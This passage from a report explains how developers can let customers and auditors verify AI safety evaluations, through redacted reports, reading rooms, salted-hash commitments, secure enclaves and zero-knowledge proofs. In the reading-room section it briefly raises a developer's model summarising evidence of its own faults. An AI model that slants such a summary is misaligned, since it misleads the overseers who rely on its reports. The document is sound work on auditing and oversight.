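All of this fits on half a page, so a developer could publish it rather than share it only under an NDA. The known gaps are the only item likely to help an attacker much. The developer can describe a serious gap in general terms until it has run the missing tests. A developer that withholds even the number of trials is probably not doing so for security reasons.

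### Redacted reports, reading rooms and shared experts

These facts help a reader interpret a score, but they don't show whether the test was any good. To judge that, someone outside the developer has to see more of the material. The RUSI report is a useful guide to how developers can allow this safely. It draws on three workshops held in late 2025 and on advice from 39 experts, including people from AI developers. The report rates different kinds of access by the risks they create. It ranks the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. Sending the model questions and reading evaluation results rank lowest overall, although the report still rates the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data as high.

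The report recommends combining technical, procedural and contractual controls. For example, a developer can provide a computer from which nobody can export files, record what visitors do on it, and require them by contract to destroy any data they hold afterwards. A customer who gets a PDF under an NDA is subject mostly to contractual controls. The report's ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, and Google supported the report. It covers outside evaluators rather than customers, but developers could use many of the same controls for both.

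The easiest option is a redacted report that gives a reason for each gap, as California requires for certain public reports. The labels "security", "trade secret" and "personal data" would be enough. The report should also state whether the missing passage affects the conclusions. A hospital, for example, can do without a paragraph about server locations, but it should ask more questions if the missing paragraph contains the only evidence that the filters work.

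In a reading room, a customer's staff can see the full report but can't take it away. The developer puts the document on a computer that can't copy, print or send it, and the visitors leave with their own notes. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for auditors, in which part of the team sees certain material on site under a restrictive NDA. They point out that companies already show sensitive information to potential buyers under carefully controlled terms. The developer would probably want to check the visitors' notes for secrets, but the rules should stop it from removing criticism.

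A small hospital might gain little from a reading room because it may have nobody who can tell a good test from a bad one. Ten hospitals could jointly hire one expert, much as European banks can share an audit under DORA. The expert would read the full results and answer questions the hospitals had agreed on beforehand, such as whether the test included medical records and whether the summary left out any serious failures. The developer would then show the results to one outside reader instead of ten. It could reject a candidate who works for a competitor, but shouldn't be able to reject one for being critical. A search in late 2026 found no published example of AI customers sharing an expert.

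An expert can sometimes review tests without repeating them. Before releasing gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous further training could make them. Few outsiders could afford to repeat that work. OpenAI instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and test records with outside assessors, and later published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. An expert working for ten hospitals could review a test of medical summaries in the same way.

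On-site access is for people who need to run their own tests or examine a model's internals. It gives them the best evidence but is the most expensive option, and a developer can't offer it to every customer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive even for visitors to see. This could work for routine records, but an outsider would have to trust the system that wrote the summary, which would be awkward if the developer's own model were summarising evidence of its own faults.

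### Fixing a test with a salted hash

Cryptography can reduce the trust these arrangements require. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to work out the file from the string, or to find a second file that gives the same string.

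Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions and wants to prove later that they didn't change them after seeing the model's answers. They can do this in four steps:

1. The tester puts the questions and the scoring rule into one file, *T*.
2. They generate a long random number, the salt *s*, and calculate the hash *h* = *H*(*s*, *T*).
3. They publish *h* before they get access to the model, and keep *s* and *T* secret.
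4. After the test, they show *s* and *T* to an auditor, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.

If the model fails 100 of the 1,000 questions, a tester who wants to please the developer could drop 60 of the failures and report 900 safe responses out of 940, or 96% instead of 90%. The auditor would notice when checking the hash, because the shortened file would have a different one.

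The salt is a secret random number mixed in with the test questions before hashing. Without it, a developer that suspects the tester is using a well-known set of questions could hash that set and see whether the result matches. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for model weights. Without added randomness, an auditor who suspects that a row of weights has certain values can confirm the guess.

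Publishing a hash of the test file takes almost no effort, and testers could start now. But the hash only shows that the file didn't change. The questions may still be poor, and the tester may have run them on the wrong model. A tester could also publish hashes for 20 tests and later mention only the one with the best result. To prevent that, testers should publish their hashes in a numbered list and account for every one.

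A developer can commit to its weights with a salted hash in the same way, but an outsider can't check this hash without seeing the weights. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are two ways to check it without revealing them.

### Running the test in secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run a test when the developer won't show its weights and the auditor won't show its questions. Their method works like this:

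1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then encrypts its model with the key, the auditor does the same with the test, and both upload their files.
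4. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The hardware signs a second statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. This statement goes into a public log.

(Computer scientists call these signed statements attestations, but no accountant is involved.)

The researchers tried this on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three existing tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models, so it produced only 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server.

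The price was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. The paper's introduction and conclusion give a multiple of 21.7, but that figure matches its price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At these rates, a test that produces 250,000 tokens would take 38 hours but cost only about $14.50, so speed and memory are bigger obstacles for the developer than price.

The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory, which reduced the share of general-knowledge questions it got right to 51.4%, from 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. A customer who uses the full model would therefore get an accurately signed score for a slightly different model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could run the full model at about five times the normal cost. They warn that larger models may not fit, because the technology they considered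 couldn't spread a secure test across several GPUs.

Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which in this prototype is Amazon. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models, so a customer checking Claude might prefer another supplier. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, which would make a false result less likely. But it would give thieves more places to attack, and a single breached enclave could leak both the weights and the questions.

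Even a perfect enclave can't show that the test questions were good or that the model behaves the same way outside a test. The result also applies only to the model the developer uploaded. Schnabl and colleagues address this second limit by running the customer's service in an enclave too. The enclave won't start if the model's hash differs from the audited model's, and each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it. This would be very useful to a hospital, but the developer would have to run the hospital's whole service on secure hardware.

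### Proving a score without showing the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer can therefore prove that a particular model earned a particular score while keeping the weights secret. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed that this works for small models. They converted each model into a series of arithmetic steps, ran it on test data, and produced, for each answer, a proof that included a hash of the weights. Anyone could then check that the same weights had produced all the answers. The proofs do reveal the general type of model.

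Liang and colleagues designed a faster method specifically for audits:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much like a salted hash.
3. The auditor then chooses the questions and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model, reports the score and produces a proof.
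5. The auditor checks the proof.

The order matters because a developer that saw the questions first could train the model to do well on them.

The proof lets the auditor check the claimed score without repeating the whole calculation. It starts with the score and works backwards through the model, replacing a claim about each layer's output with claims about its input and weights. The last claim about an input concerns the auditor's own questions, so the auditor can check it directly. The auditor checks the claims about the weights against the commitment.

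Each step relies on the fact that a table of 2^*n* numbers corresponds to a unique polynomial. The polynomials for two different tables agree at a randomly chosen point with probability at most *n*/*q*, where *q* is the number of values each coordinate can take, about 2^255 in this system. A developer that altered even one number in a table would therefore almost certainly fail a check at a single random point.

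Making the proof is the slow part, and three recent papers report how long it takes. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues estimated times for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

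| Source | Model | Time to make one proof | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds | A run on 16 tokens, using ordinary processors |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | A complete run with zkLLM |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | The main operations for 512 tokens, on one GPU |
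| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | The same operations |

The last two rows are estimates, because Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on artificial data and added up the results rather than timing a complete proof for a real model. The estimates also leave out the commitment to the weights, which would take about half an hour for the largest model, although the developer has to do it only once. If each of 1,000 questions needed its own proof at 131 seconds, the test would take about 36 hours on one GPU.

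The leading developers don't publish the size of their models, but they probably have far more than 13 billion parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied a proof system to DeepSeek-V3, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, but described the work as still computationally intensive. The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds where zkLLM takes minutes, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights, so a developer may not want to use it.

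Liang and colleagues' method hides the weights from the auditor but, unlike the enclave, shows the questions to the developer, so the auditor can't safely reuse those questions on the developer's next model. It would be a poor choice for a secret test about biological weapons, unless the developer was allowed to see the questions anyway.

The method also supports only a limited kind of score, the probability the model assigns to fixed texts, which could include a refusal to a dangerous request. As described, it doesn't score text that the model writes itself, such as a discharge summary. When South and colleagues worked with models that write text, they needed a separate proof for every token. A proof of the score also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate from their system as a general guarantee of safety.

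A valid proof also doesn't show that customers get the model that earned the score, since the developer could test one model and sell a cheaper one. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge individual answers. The hospital gets its summary immediately, and if it challenges the summary later, the developer has to prove that the committed weights could have produced it. If the developer used a cheaper model for 5% of the hospital's summaries, 60 random challenges would catch it about 95% of the time. The challenges wouldn't reveal changes to the filters around the model, which the proof doesn't cover, so the hospital would have to ask about those separately.
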